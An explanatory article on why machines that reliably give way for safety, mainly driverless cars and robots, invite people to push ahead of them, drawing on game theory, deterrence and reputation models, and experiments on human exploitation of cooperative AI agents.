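# Safety-motivated deference in AI agents and the incentive it gives others to push

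## What does it mean for a machine to defer for safety's sake?

Safety-motivated deference is a machine's built-in policy of giving way whenever a conflict with someone else could cause harm. The usual example comes from driving. *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an essay in the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, opens with an imagined scene in Phoenix in which a man steps out against a "don't walk" signal in front of a driverless taxi that has a green light. The taxi stops at once, and he strolls across without acknowledging it because he knew it would stop. PCMag's *Men Stall Waymo Driverless Car to Catcall Female Passenger Inside* (2024) describes a real case in San Francisco, where two men held a driverless Waymo taxi at a green light by standing in front of it.

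In the Phoenix scene the car does what its designers intended, and nobody is harmed. But if people learn that stepping out always works, more of them have a reason to do it, including people who would have waited for a human driver. Cars are the clearest example of this problem, and much of the early writing on it is about them, but the same reasoning applies to any machine designed to back off, such as a delivery robot on a pavement or a software agent that negotiates on someone's behalf.

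### Why it matters that deference is a policy

A human driver who lets a pedestrian cross gives something up, but the pedestrian could not have counted on it. The pedestrian also learns little about the next driver, who may be late for work, drunk, or looking at a phone, so it is hard to plan on drivers giving way.

A machine's policy of deferring is set before it meets anyone, so people can learn about it by watching others, reading about it or trying it, and then adjust their behaviour to suit. If a company runs the same software on all its cars, what people learn from one car applies to the whole fleet. Ophelia Deroy, a philosopher who studies how people treat cooperative machines, says in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people will use a robot selfishly once they realise it will be "cooperative no matter what". A robot that cooperated only some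 of the time, or only with people who had cooperated first, would be a much less inviting target.

A car that stops for a pedestrian who has priority at a crossing is simply obeying traffic law. A machine defers when it gives way regardless of who is entitled to go first, and the driving literature reserves the word *bullying* for forcing a vehicle to yield when it has the right of way. In practice, compliance and deference can be hard to tell apart. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) points to unmarked junctions, pavements and pedestrianised areas, where the law sets no clear priority and people have to settle who goes first between themselves.

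### Yielding to strangers and obeying owners

A driverless taxi acts on behalf of its *principals*, the passenger and the company that runs it. A pedestrian in the road is a *counterparty*, someone whose interests conflict with theirs. The taxi obeys a principal when it pulls over at the passenger's request, but if it stops for a pedestrian who has no right to be there, it yields to a counterparty and delays the passenger.

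Here, "deference" means only yielding to counterparties. AI safety researchers also use the word for an AI system's acceptance of correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it, which is a separate question. A machine could obey its owner in everything and still give way to every stranger, or the reverse. The two kinds of deference can also conflict, as they did in San Francisco, where the passenger wanted to leave but the car stayed because of the men in front of it.

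### Why designers choose it

The case for deference is mostly arithmetic. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, put delay and collision on one scale by asking how many seconds a person would give up to avoid being hit. For a real collision in traffic, they would expect an answer in the millions. If the answer is one million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, a stop that takes five seconds is worth making whenever it removes a collision risk greater than five in a million, or one in 200,000. The risk is well above that when someone has already stepped into the road. If each encounter is considered separately, these numbers justify stopping every time. The calculation leaves out how stopping affects the next pedestrian.

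Liability also gives manufacturers a reason to build cars that defer. Volvo and Google both said that they would accept liability for collisions involving their driverless vehicles. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, an article in Maclean's, concluded that to keep such a promise, a manufacturer has to build cars that avoid any contact with pedestrians and cyclists. The manufacturer would have to pay for a collision, whereas the passenger bears most of the burden of a slow journey.

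A machine may also defer because it cannot tell what is safe. Cruise, a driverless-car company that General Motors owned, told Guzman (2023), in *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers*, that caution was integral to its design when a car was unsure of the safest path, and that its cars sometimes paused for long periods as a result. Waymo gave a similar reason for a car that stopped in an intersection one morning and backed up traffic until staff came to move it. These cars were not facing an adversary, but software that cannot reliably tell a person who is testing it from one who has tripped will have to treat them alike, and few designers would have the car drive on in both cases.

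A vehicle often has a cruder safety system beneath its planning software. Camara and Fox describe one that stops the vehicle if its lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, detects any obstruction within a short range. It does this regardless of who is in the way, why they are there, or who has priority, so a car with a sophisticated model of pedestrian behaviour could still stop for anyone at the last moment.

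Stopping is not always safe. In August 2026, a human driver in Denver ran into the back of a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting* makes the broader complaint that these cars tend to stop in the middle of the road whenever they perceive a problem, which human motorists know can make things worse.

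### The freezing robot problem

A cautious robot among people may make little or no progress because it keeps stopping. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*, a term that goes back to Trautman and Krause's *Unfreezing the robot* (2010). Later writers use the term for cases where people exploit the robot, which was not part of its original meaning.

Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), explains the mechanism. The robot's planning software predicts where each nearby person will be over the next few moments. Because the predictions are uncertain, each one is a region, which grows as the software looks further ahead. In a dense crowd, these regions soon cover the floor, so the software classes every route forward as unsafe, and the robot halts or makes some pointless evasive movement.

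Trautman argues that better prediction isn't enough to keep a robot from getting stuck in a crowd. Even with perfect predictions of where everyone is heading, a planner will get stuck when people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder, because it treats their paths as fixed when they would have made room. He tested this in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. A planner that ignored human cooperation also behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best planner that modelled it.

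*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, a 2024 paper, extends the term to robots that never quite stop, such as a car creeping across an intersection, and to robots that move too aggressively. It cites one study in which performance fell threefold at crowd densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots stopped completely only once density reached 0.55.

Camara and Fox attribute the robot's stalling to pedestrians who have worked out that it always yields, and who may eventually push in front of it at every encounter. Soni and Fox use the term in the same way. Trautman's robot also stalls, but for a different reason, and the remedies conflict. Trautman's remedy relies on people to make room for the robot, but if Camara and Fox are right, people who have learned the robot's policy will stop making room.

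### The game of chicken

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for this kind of conflict, called the *game of chicken*. Two drivers speed towards each other. The one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves, they crash. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the model to ordinary crosswalks, where "pedestrians routinely play the game of chicken" (quoted by UC Santa Cruz).

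In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) paid volunteers two cents a point to play a version of the game. The table shows the payoffs, with "yield" and "push" replacing the neutral symbols the players saw. The first number in each cell is the person's payoff and the second is the machine's.

| | Machine yields | Machine pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Person yields** | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
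| **Person pushes** | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

If both yield, each side gets 70 points, or $1.40. If only one pushes, that side gets 100 points and the other gets 20. If both push, neither gets anything.

If the person expects the machine to yield, pushing is the better choice, because it brings 100 points and yielding brings 70. If the person expects the machine to push, yielding is better, because it brings 20 points and pushing brings none. The machine faces the same choice with the same points. In chicken, then, a player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do, whereas in the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma the selfish choice scores higher whatever the other player does. This makes managing expectations very important in chicken.

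Two of the four outcomes are stable, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. In one, the person pushes and the machine yields, and in the other the roles are reversed. Each side gets 80 points more when the other yields, so each has a strong interest in not being the one that yields. Millard-Ball remarks that it helps to be a sociopath who would rather die than lose, and that autonomous vehicles cannot behave like that.

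If the designers fix the machine's choice at "yield" in advance, the right-hand column of the table no longer applies, and the person chooses between a certain 70 and a certain 100. Pushing gains the person 30 points and loses the machine's side 50, so their combined total falls from 140 to 120. The designers' choice is defensible, because yielding to somebody who is already pushing earns the machine's side 20 points instead of none. But it also removes the only risk the table attached to pushing. A machine that sometimes held firm would restore that risk, and how often it would need to do so depends on the payoffs.

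The worst outcome in a laboratory payoff table is zero, whereas a real collision is a catastrophe, and much worse for the pedestrian than for the car. Millard-Ball notes that pedestrians today generally give way to cars even when they have priority, because they have more to lose and cannot rule out that the driver is drunk or distracted. When a machine defers, the physically stronger party yields instead, because its makers count the pedestrian's injury as a loss of their own.

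### When deference invites pushing

Others will take advantage of an agent's deference only if they can predict that it will yield, gain something when it does, and expect no harm to themselves later.

To predict that a driverless car will stop for them, pedestrians must first recognise it as driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that, while driverless cars still share the road with ordinary ones, pedestrians may not know which is which and may wait to be sure. That protection seems weak where the driverless cars have a spinning sensor on the roof. Even a car that would always choose to stop still needs enough distance to brake.

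The cars have also become less predictable than the simple model assumes. In an informal test, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks*, tried to cross in front of Waymos at a crosswalk more than twenty times. They stopped for him about three times in ten, but he could make one stop by darting into the street, so barging in worked better than waiting politely. A Waymo product manager says in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive become disruptive. "Always yields" is therefore an idealisation of the cars now on the road, though they still seem to make an emergency stop for a person directly in front.

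The other party usually gains time by pushing ahead of a deferential machine, and has little reason to push where going first is worth nothing. Karpus and colleagues open with a driver in slow traffic who sees someone waiting to join from a side road, and they ask what that driver would do if the waiting vehicle were a self-driving car with nobody in it. Refusing to let it in saves a few seconds. Deroy worries that many such refusals would leave autonomous cars stuck in queues of their own at the side of the road.

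People in traffic restrain one another partly through small consequences after the fact. Karpus and colleagues mention guilt and the unpleasantness of angry looks, and observe that a self-driving car cannot give anyone an angry look. Its cameras could in principle allow a harsher response, since a city could use the footage to issue fines. Changing Lanes predicts that this will never happen in the West, because operators need the public's goodwill too much to go after pedestrians. The law has also been moving the other way. Virginia decriminalised jaywalking in 2020, Denver and California in 2023, and New York City in 2024.

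## Why would predictable yielding encourage others to push?

### How much firmness deters

The payoffs that Karpus and colleagues gave their volunteers make it possible to calculate how often a machine must hold firm to make pushing a bad bet. Suppose it holds firm with probability *q* and yields otherwise. A person who pushes then averages 100(1 − *q*) points, and a person who yields averages 70(1 − *q*) + 20*q*, or 70 − 50*q*. Pushing is the better choice while

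100(1 − *q*) > 70 − 50*q*, which simplifies to *q* < 0.6.

So the machine would have to hold firm in more than six encounters out of ten before a purely self-interested person did better by giving way. No designer of a car would consider that. But the threshold is so high only because the worst result in the laboratory is going home with nothing. If a crash instead costs the person *C* points, the condition becomes

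*q* < 30 / (50 + *C*).

The 30 is what a person gains by pushing past a machine that yields, and the 50 + *C* is that gain plus the 20 + *C* a person loses by pushing into one that holds firm. The threshold falls to 3% when *C* is 950 and to 0.3% when *C* is 9,950.

On a real street, the threshold for waiting would be lower still. If a collision again counts as a loss of a million seconds on Soni and Fox's scale, a pedestrian who saves five seconds by stepping out should wait whenever the chance of the car driving on is more than about five in a million. A very slight doubt about whether the driver will stop is therefore enough to keep a sensible person on the kerb. The Sequential Chicken model in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) builds on the same idea.

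### Why never yielding is not the answer

If a 3% chance of holding firm deters people, a 100% chance will deter them too, and the machine would then collect 100 points instead of about 70 from everyone who gives way. But some people push whatever the machine does, perhaps because they are children, drunk, or not looking. Suppose they are 5% of the people the machine meets, and each side loses 950 points in a crash.

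If the machine always yields, the other 95% push as well, because pushing is safe, and the machine gets 20 points every time. If it never yields, the 95% give way and it gets 100 points from each of them, but it crashes into the remaining 5%, so it averages 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 950, or 47.5. If it holds firm just over 3% of the time, the 95% still give way, and it averages 70.9 points with them and −9.1 with the 5%, or about 66.9 overall.

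| Machine's policy | What the other 95% do | Machine's average | Both sides together | Crashes per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | Push | 20 | 120 | 0 |
| Holds firm just over 3% of the time | Yield | 66.9 | 135.4 | 1.5 |
| Never yields | Yield | 47.5 | 19 | 50 |

Calibrated firmness scores the most points, both for the machine and for the two sides combined. But only the machine that always yields has no crashes, so anyone who thinks a machine should never knowingly accept a collision will prefer it. A rate of 1.5 crashes per 1,000 encounters would be appalling for a taxi, although a higher *C* lowers it. When *C* is 9,950, a machine just above the new threshold of 0.3% crashes about 0.15 times per 1,000 encounters.

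The results also change abruptly at the threshold. A machine that holds firm 2.9% of the time deters nobody, so everyone pushes and it crashes in 29 encounters out of 1,000. It averages about −8 points, worse than if it had yielded to everybody. Above the threshold, each extra percentage point of firmness lowers the machine's average by only a fifth of a point. A designer unsure of the right figure would therefore lose much less by aiming too high than by aiming slightly too low.

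The case against never yielding also depends on how many people push regardless of what the machine does. If they were fewer than 3% of the people it met, the machine would score best by never yielding, though the others would get only 20 points for giving way instead of about 70. This 3% cutoff falls as the crash penalty *C* rises, in exactly the same way as the threshold does. With *C* at 9,950, three such people in a thousand are enough to make never yielding the wrong policy, and any busy pavement will have that many.

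### What the counterparty has to know and feel

These numbers hold only for a counterparty who knows *q*, weighs small risks correctly and feels no obligation to behave well.

People are deterred by the *q* they believe in. A machine that holds firm 10% of the time but has a reputation for always yielding will still crash sometimes, without deterring anyone from pushing. A machine that always yields but has a reputation for holding firm would do better, because it would avoid crashes and people would leave it alone for as long as the reputation lasted.

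Small risks are hard to weigh. When *C* is 9,950, the difference between 0.3% and 0.03% decides whether pushing is worthwhile, but few people at a kerb could tell a 0.3% machine from a 0.03% one. If people treat any risk below 1% as zero, everyone will push against a machine set just above 0.3%, and the machine will average about −10 points. Some evidence suggests that people on the road do not calculate the way textbooks assume. In *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, 32 pairs of drivers and pedestrians met in linked simulators. Their behaviour varied greatly from pair to pair and did not match the Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is the best reply to the other's.

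Social norms against pushing help protect a machine that yields. If pushing in front of someone makes a person feel guilty, and the guilt is as bad as losing *g* points, the threshold becomes (30 − *g*) / (50 + *C*). Once *g* reaches 30, people have no incentive to push even if the machine always yields. Karpus and colleagues doubted that guilt would restrain people who deal with machines, but *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that algorithm exploitation, the habit of treating a cooperative machine more selfishly than a cooperative person, does not appear in every culture. The same deferential machine might therefore be exploited more in one country than in another.

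### The credibility problem

All of this assumes that the machine would actually hold firm. In the laboratory game both players choose at once, so neither can react to the other, but a car can react. By the time it has to act on its 3%, the person is already in the road, and braking earns 20 points while driving on loses 950. A machine built to put safety first will brake. Anyone who understands its design can work this out in advance, so the threat won't deter them even if nobody has tested it yet.

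Nuclear deterrence theory has long faced the same difficulty. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it sincerely intends to retaliate, although retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and would be plainly wrong. He argues that a rational and morally good agent in this position cannot form the intention, however useful it would be. A rational intention must be based on reasons for doing the act, and here the conclusive reasons are all against retaliating. The agent could pledge to retaliate, but the pledge would not amount to a rational intention.

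The obvious solution is to bluff, which Kavka grants will usually be promising. But bluffing fails when the defender is a poor liar, makes decisions as a group, or faces a shrewd opponent who knows it well. At least two of these conditions apply to a company that runs driverless cars, because many people inside and outside the company have a say in how its cars brake, and strangers watch the cars brake every day.

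Kavka's argument supports a threat made by a car less well than one made by a superpower. He thinks it would be right to form the intention to retaliate, if one could, when the offence and the punishment are both enormous and roughly equal. On the street, a pedestrian who delayed a car by a few seconds could be punished with a broken leg or death. A very small *q* narrows the gap in expected harm, but someone would still have to program the car to drive at a person it could have avoided.

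Another response is to take the choice away beforehand. The central claim of *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", and one of its examples is taking the right of way from a taxi. Suppose a buyer sends an agent who has authority to pay at most $16,000 for a house, and the board that could raise the limit will not meet for months. If the seller knows all this and has made no commitment of his own, the buyer has won. Software looks like an ideal agent of this kind because it follows its instructions and does not back down out of fear.

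But such a commitment works only if the other side can see it, and people can see that driverless cars are committed to stopping. That leaves the pedestrian free to commit first. Schelling points out that someone known to be out of reach of messages has an advantage, because no threat can deter him. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb while looking at a phone has this advantage. For all he knows, a human driver might not have noticed him either, but a driverless car scans the road continuously, so he can expect it to have seen him.

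### How people learn the policy

Pedestrians can learn from experience, without reasoning any of this out. The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016) says that people who don't already know that automated vehicles will defer to them will find out by encountering the vehicles.

How long this takes depends on the stakes. Suppose someone initially regards every value of *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then sees the machine yield *n* times without ever holding firm. By a standard rule of probability, they should estimate the chance that it holds firm next time as 1/(*n* + 2). At the laboratory's stakes they would push at the first meeting, because their initial estimate of 1/2 is already below 0.6. With *C* at 950 they would start to push after seeing the machine yield 32 times, and with *C* at 9,950 after 332 times.

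Few pedestrians will go through 332 encounters of their own before making up their minds, but they can watch other people, whose encounters are just as informative when the whole fleet shares the same software. The useful evidence comes from people bold enough to push, because someone who waits for a car to pass never finds out what it would have done if they had stepped out. More cautious pedestrians can copy the bold ones later. Some people do test how far they can push. In Soni and Fox's trial with a real vehicle, three crossings ended in an emergency stop. The pedestrians involved all said that they had been deliberately testing the person with the stop control, and that they would have been less aggressive without that protection.

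A machine might try to teach the opposite lesson by standing firm early. Economists have studied this tactic using Reinhard Selten's chain-store game. A chain with branches in 20 towns faces one possible rival in each, one after another. Fighting a rival costs the chain more than sharing the market, so it would fight only to deter later rivals. In the last town there are no later rivals, so the chain shares. The rival in the nineteenth town can foresee this and knows that the chain has no reason to fight there either, because a fight would deter nobody. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters.

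Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little uncertainty about the chain's payoffs is enough to change this result. If rivals think there is a small chance that the chain likes fighting, even a chain that doesn't can gain by fighting early, because this keeps rivals unsure which kind they face. Human drivers benefit from similar uncertainty, since the few who are drunk or vicious make pedestrians wary of all the others. A driverless fleet has no such drivers, and its owner's assurances about safety remove much of the remaining doubt.

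Like the chain, and unlike a private motorist, the operator of a thousand taxis has a reason to care about its reputation with the next pedestrian. Schelling remarks that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it has to keep up its reputation for later cases. But the taxi operator would have to hit someone to protect its reputation, while the insurer only has to go to court.

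### Millard-Ball's crosswalk

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies this reasoning to a pedestrian at a crosswalk by comparing two games of chicken. The pedestrian yields to a human driver but crosses in front of a driverless car, which yields.

The threshold explains why replacing human drivers makes such a difference. Human drivers do not want to hit anyone, but some are not paying attention, and for a pedestrian at the kerb this has the same effect as a small *q*. With *C* at 9,950, waiting is the better choice if even one driver in 300 fails to notice the pedestrian. Inattention therefore deters pedestrians without drivers intending it, and a reliably attentive car lacks that deterrent. Millard-Ball, as quoted in Maclean's, writes that human drivers "retain the credible threat that they will collide with jaywalking pedestrians".

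His model assumes that the car has room to brake, that pedestrians can recognise it as driverless, and that it obeys the law. He also told The Register that there must be enough driverless cars on the road for pushing to be worth the trouble. Existing customs matter too. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* contrasts Manhattan, where pedestrians often assert their right of way and drivers expect it, with the many American places where pedestrians let cars go first regardless of the law. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* adds that such customs sustain themselves, because where pedestrians normally wait, stepping out is more dangerous, so they have more reason to wait. A car that yields everywhere would break this cycle, and behaviour would probably change most in places where pedestrians now wait.

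Given these assumptions, Millard-Ball predicts that pedestrians will be able to behave "with impunity", even in the middle of a block. Stepping into the street or acting unpredictably will be enough to make a car slow down. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he compares being a passenger to driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds. He had not tried stepping in front of a driverless car himself, and he does not expect everybody to take advantage. He told The Register that some people would let the cars through.

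*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) reaches the same result for a cyclist at a zebra crossing. In its model, the cyclist gains 20 points for riding across in front of a car that stops and loses 500 in a collision. Stopping is the driverless car's best choice whatever the cyclist does, so the cyclist always rides. When a 15-point fine for crossing out of turn is added, the cyclist yields and the car goes.

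The fine alone does not produce that reversal. It cuts the reward for riding from 20 to 5, which is still more than the 3 points a cyclist originally got for waiting while the car waited too. Michieli and Badia also raised those 3 points to 15, and without this change the cyclist would still ride in front of a car that always stops. They also assumed that every offender pays, which no real system of fines achieves.

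### When pushing is a social loss

Millard-Ball also sees some good in this. In his account for planners, he imagines children playing basketball on residential streets and cyclists riding in the middle of the lane. *Driving change* describes city centres where cars drop people off at the edge, and where some of the land now used for parking, which can be nearly a third of the total, becomes available for other uses. According to Maclean's, streets were places for trade and play before the motor car, and cars and trucks killed 7,000 children in the United States in 1925 alone. North American cities responded by clearing people off the road, and cars that yield would let people use some of it again.

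Part of what he predicts is pedestrians exercising a legal right rather than bullying cars. American law gives them priority at crosswalks, but the authorities almost never enforce it, and most people don't dare to insist on it. Driverless cars could make it safe to insist.

Even when the pedestrian has no right to go first, pushing may only shift a delay from one person to another. Suppose someone who would have waited eight seconds steps out and makes a taxi wait eight seconds. If the taxi has one passenger, the total delay is unchanged. If it is empty, nobody in it loses time. The laboratory payoffs don't reflect this possibility, because a push there cuts the combined total from 140 points to 120. On a road, two parties who both hold back may both wait, each waving the other on. In the earlier table, calibrated firmness has a higher combined score than constant yielding only because of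 that 20-point difference. Where pushing merely changes who waits, a firmer machine saves no time overall and adds some crashes.

Pushing can waste more time than it saves when it delays more people than it helps. If the same eight-second push holds up a bus with 30 passengers, they lose a total of 240 seconds. Some pushing saves nobody any time, as when the two men in San Francisco held a Waymo at a green light to bother the woman inside. They delayed her and also gave her more serious things to worry about.

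Pushing can also be dangerous when the car stops. The car may be hit from behind, as the Waymo in Denver was. A pedestrian who is used to driverless cars may also step in front of a human-driven one, or leave too little room to brake. Michieli and Badia simulated a million crossings at different shares of driverless cars and found that collisions became rarer as the share rose, even though cyclists were bolder. But they assumed that cyclists can always tell which kind of car is coming, so the simulation leaves out the danger of mistaking a human-driven car for a driverless one.

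The small delays from yielding can also add up to more time than yielding saves. If a new pedestrian reaches a crossing every five seconds, and each takes five seconds to cross, a car that yields to all of them never moves, even though letting it through would delay a few people by only a few seconds each. David Fields, a transport planner quoted in *Driving change*, thinks that vehicles could come to a complete stop in places such as lower Manhattan and the French Quarter of New Orleans. Driverless cars might also hold one another up. Millard-Ball points out that each could safely cut in front of another because the other will brake, and that congestion could get worse if they all did it. Pedestrians would gain nothing in this case, because both the winners and the losers are motorists.

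Passengers can also choose not to put up with the delays. In one of the three futures that Scientific American takes from Millard-Ball's article, driverless cars become so slow in towns that people go back to driving themselves. They would regain the advantage that human drivers have at the crosswalk, because pedestrians would again have to consider that a driver might be drunk or distracted.

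## Do people take advantage of machines they expect to be cooperative?

The argument so far depends on people taking advantage of machines they expect to give way, but they may not. Drivers often let each other in when they could get away with refusing, and they might do the same for machines. Karpus and colleagues tested this in nine online experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. Each person played one game once, against either another person or an AI agent, for a bonus of up to two dollars.

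### Distrust or exploitation

Earlier studies found that people cooperate less with machines than with one another, but did not settle why. People may distrust machines, expecting them to be selfish, and so protect themselves. Or they may take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate, which is called algorithm exploitation. Giving machines a reputation for kindness would reduce distrust but invite more exploitation.

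To distinguish distrust from exploitation, the researchers asked participants to predict their partner's choice as well as make their own. If people cooperate less with an AI because they distrust it, they should also predict less cooperation from it. If they are exploiting it, they should predict the same cooperation from both kinds of partner, and cooperate less with the AI only in games where exploiting a cooperative partner earns them more. In each game, the AI cooperated at the rate the researchers had recorded between people.

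The clearest test is the Trust game. The first player can either end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for the second player with nothing for the first. By the time the second player chooses, the first has already cooperated, so distrust is no longer a reason not to cooperate.

In the other games in the table, the players move simultaneously. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 70 points each and two defectors get 30 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets nothing. In Chicken, cooperating means yielding.

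| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human in every game, with no statistically significant differences. But they cooperated less with the AI in the first three games. Among those who expected their partner to cooperate, 73% yielded to a human in chicken and 57% yielded to an AI. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the figures were 71% and 54%.

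The Chicken results count against distrust as an explanation for another reason. A player who expects the machine to push does better by yielding, so distrust would make people yield to machines more often than to humans, but they yielded less often.

The gap in the Trust game is far too large to be chance, but the gaps in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma are less certain. The team used one-sided tests because it had predicted the direction of the effect, and these gave p-values of 0.025 for Chicken and 0.028 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both results would narrowly miss the conventional 5% threshold on the more usual two-sided test.

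### Why Stag Hunt matters

People might also defect because they enjoy beating a machine. In the Trust game, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns the player more money and also puts them ahead of their partner, so defection in these games could reflect either greed or rivalry.

The Stag Hunt game can help test whether people defect to beat a machine rather than to earn more points. Each player gets 100 points if both cooperate. A player who defects gets 50 whatever the partner does, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A player who defects against a cooperative machine therefore gets 50 points fewer than by cooperating, but leaves the machine with zero. Someone who mainly wanted to outscore the machine would still defect.

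Few people took advantage of the AI. The gap between 86% and 80% was not significant, and 91% of those who expected the AI to cooperate also cooperated. The figure for a human partner was 98%, a small difference that Karpus and colleagues attribute to people being less confident in their predictions about the AI. People seem to treat a machine well when they also benefit from doing so. There was little sign of hostility towards the AI, which is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to discourage pushing by changing what people gain from it.

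### Kindness and guilt

A second player in the Trust game might reason that the first player cooperated out of self-interest, hoping for 70 points instead of 30, and so is owed nothing. The team designed another game, Reciprocity, to remove this excuse. The first player chooses whether to continue. If they do, the second player can either stop or hand the final decision back, which is a pure kindness because it cannot earn them more than stopping would. The first player then chooses between a dollar each and two dollars for themselves with nothing for the other.

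Among first players, 43% chose to share when the kind partner was human, compared with 22% when it was an AI. Each group had only about 50 people, but the difference is in the same direction as in the Trust game. Those who took everything from the AI also reported significantly less guilt than those who took everything from a person.

Four of the nine experiments were replications with different descriptions of the AI. In one version, participants learned that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and they still exploited it in the Trust game. In chicken, however, more people yielded to the AI than before. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative during the COVID-19 pandemic. The evidence for exploitation is therefore weaker in chicken, the game that most resembles a conflict on the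 road, than in the Trust game.

Hostility to outsiders doesn't explain these results well either. People cooperate less with members of other groups, but earlier research traced this to expecting less cooperation from them, whereas participants here expected a lot of cooperation from the AI.

### The United States and Japan

The team later ran the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American players. In the Trust game, 66% of Japanese second players cooperated with a human and 56% with an AI, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 41% cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI. Only the American players showed large gaps between cooperation with humans and with AI.

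*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* also compares how people felt after exploiting a cooperative partner. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese players who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, and American players at 0.7. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5. Guilt might therefore protect AI from exploitation in Japan, although the researchers stress that they found only a correlation. They also caution that "culture" in their study means only country of residence.

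These results are better evidence that exploitation is weaker in Japan than that it is absent there. In the two games combined, among players who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61% of Japanese players cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. A study of this size would detect a true difference that large only 23% of the time. The difference between the countries was statistically clear in the Trust game but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and nobody in Japan played the Chicken game.

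A British study cited by the team also found exploitation, so the American result is not unique.

### What happens when people know the partner is a machine

In repeated games, unlike a single game, a machine can show that it is cooperative, and people who had merely distrusted it should begin to trust it. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) studied what happens when bots reveal that they are bots. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions*, bots that passed as human were better at getting their partners to cooperate, and cooperation fell once they disclosed their identity.

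Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that people kept their initial bias against bots even though the bots kept cooperating. Simple distrust would explain the initial bias, but it is less clear why distrust would persist despite so much contrary evidence. Exploitation fits that persistence better, although repeated games cannot separate the two explanations as cleanly as the one-shot games do, because players may also withhold cooperation to punish an earlier move or build a reputation.

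Karpus and colleagues consider whether concealing that a partner is a machine would stop people from exploiting it. They warn that if people can never be sure whether a partner is human, they may start exploiting humans more as well.

Later experiments replaced the simple bots with language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) suggests that people expect these to be cooperative too. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play 150 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, 50 against a supposed human, 50 against a supposed rule-based program and 50 against a language model. All three opponents were in fact GPT-4 Turbo. Participants' beliefs about their opponent changed how often they cooperated, but 30 people are too few to support much more than that.

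A much larger experiment, reported in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), bears more directly on deference. In it, 1,152 students in three Chinese cities played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before choosing. Some partners were human, and others were GPT-4 agents with one of three personas. The cooperative agent sought the best joint result and consistently kept its promises. The selfish agent pursued its own interest. The fair agent balanced both players' interests while slightly favouring its own, and it occasionally broke a promise to cooperate.

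When participants knew what their partners were, they cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents than with humans, even though they rated those agents as more trustworthy and likeable. They cooperated about as much with the fair agents as with humans, and least with the selfish agents. When asked to guess how others had treated the cooperative agents, participants were split between expecting people to return the kindness and expecting them to exploit it.

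The pattern was the same when Wang and colleagues told participants only that their partners might be humans or machines. This suggests that unconditional cooperation puts an agent at a disadvantage whatever its label, though participants may have guessed whether their partners were machines. The study doesn't establish that an occasional broken promise earns respect, because the agents differed in their messages as well as their choices, and the researchers describe the link between broken promises and cooperation as a correlation.

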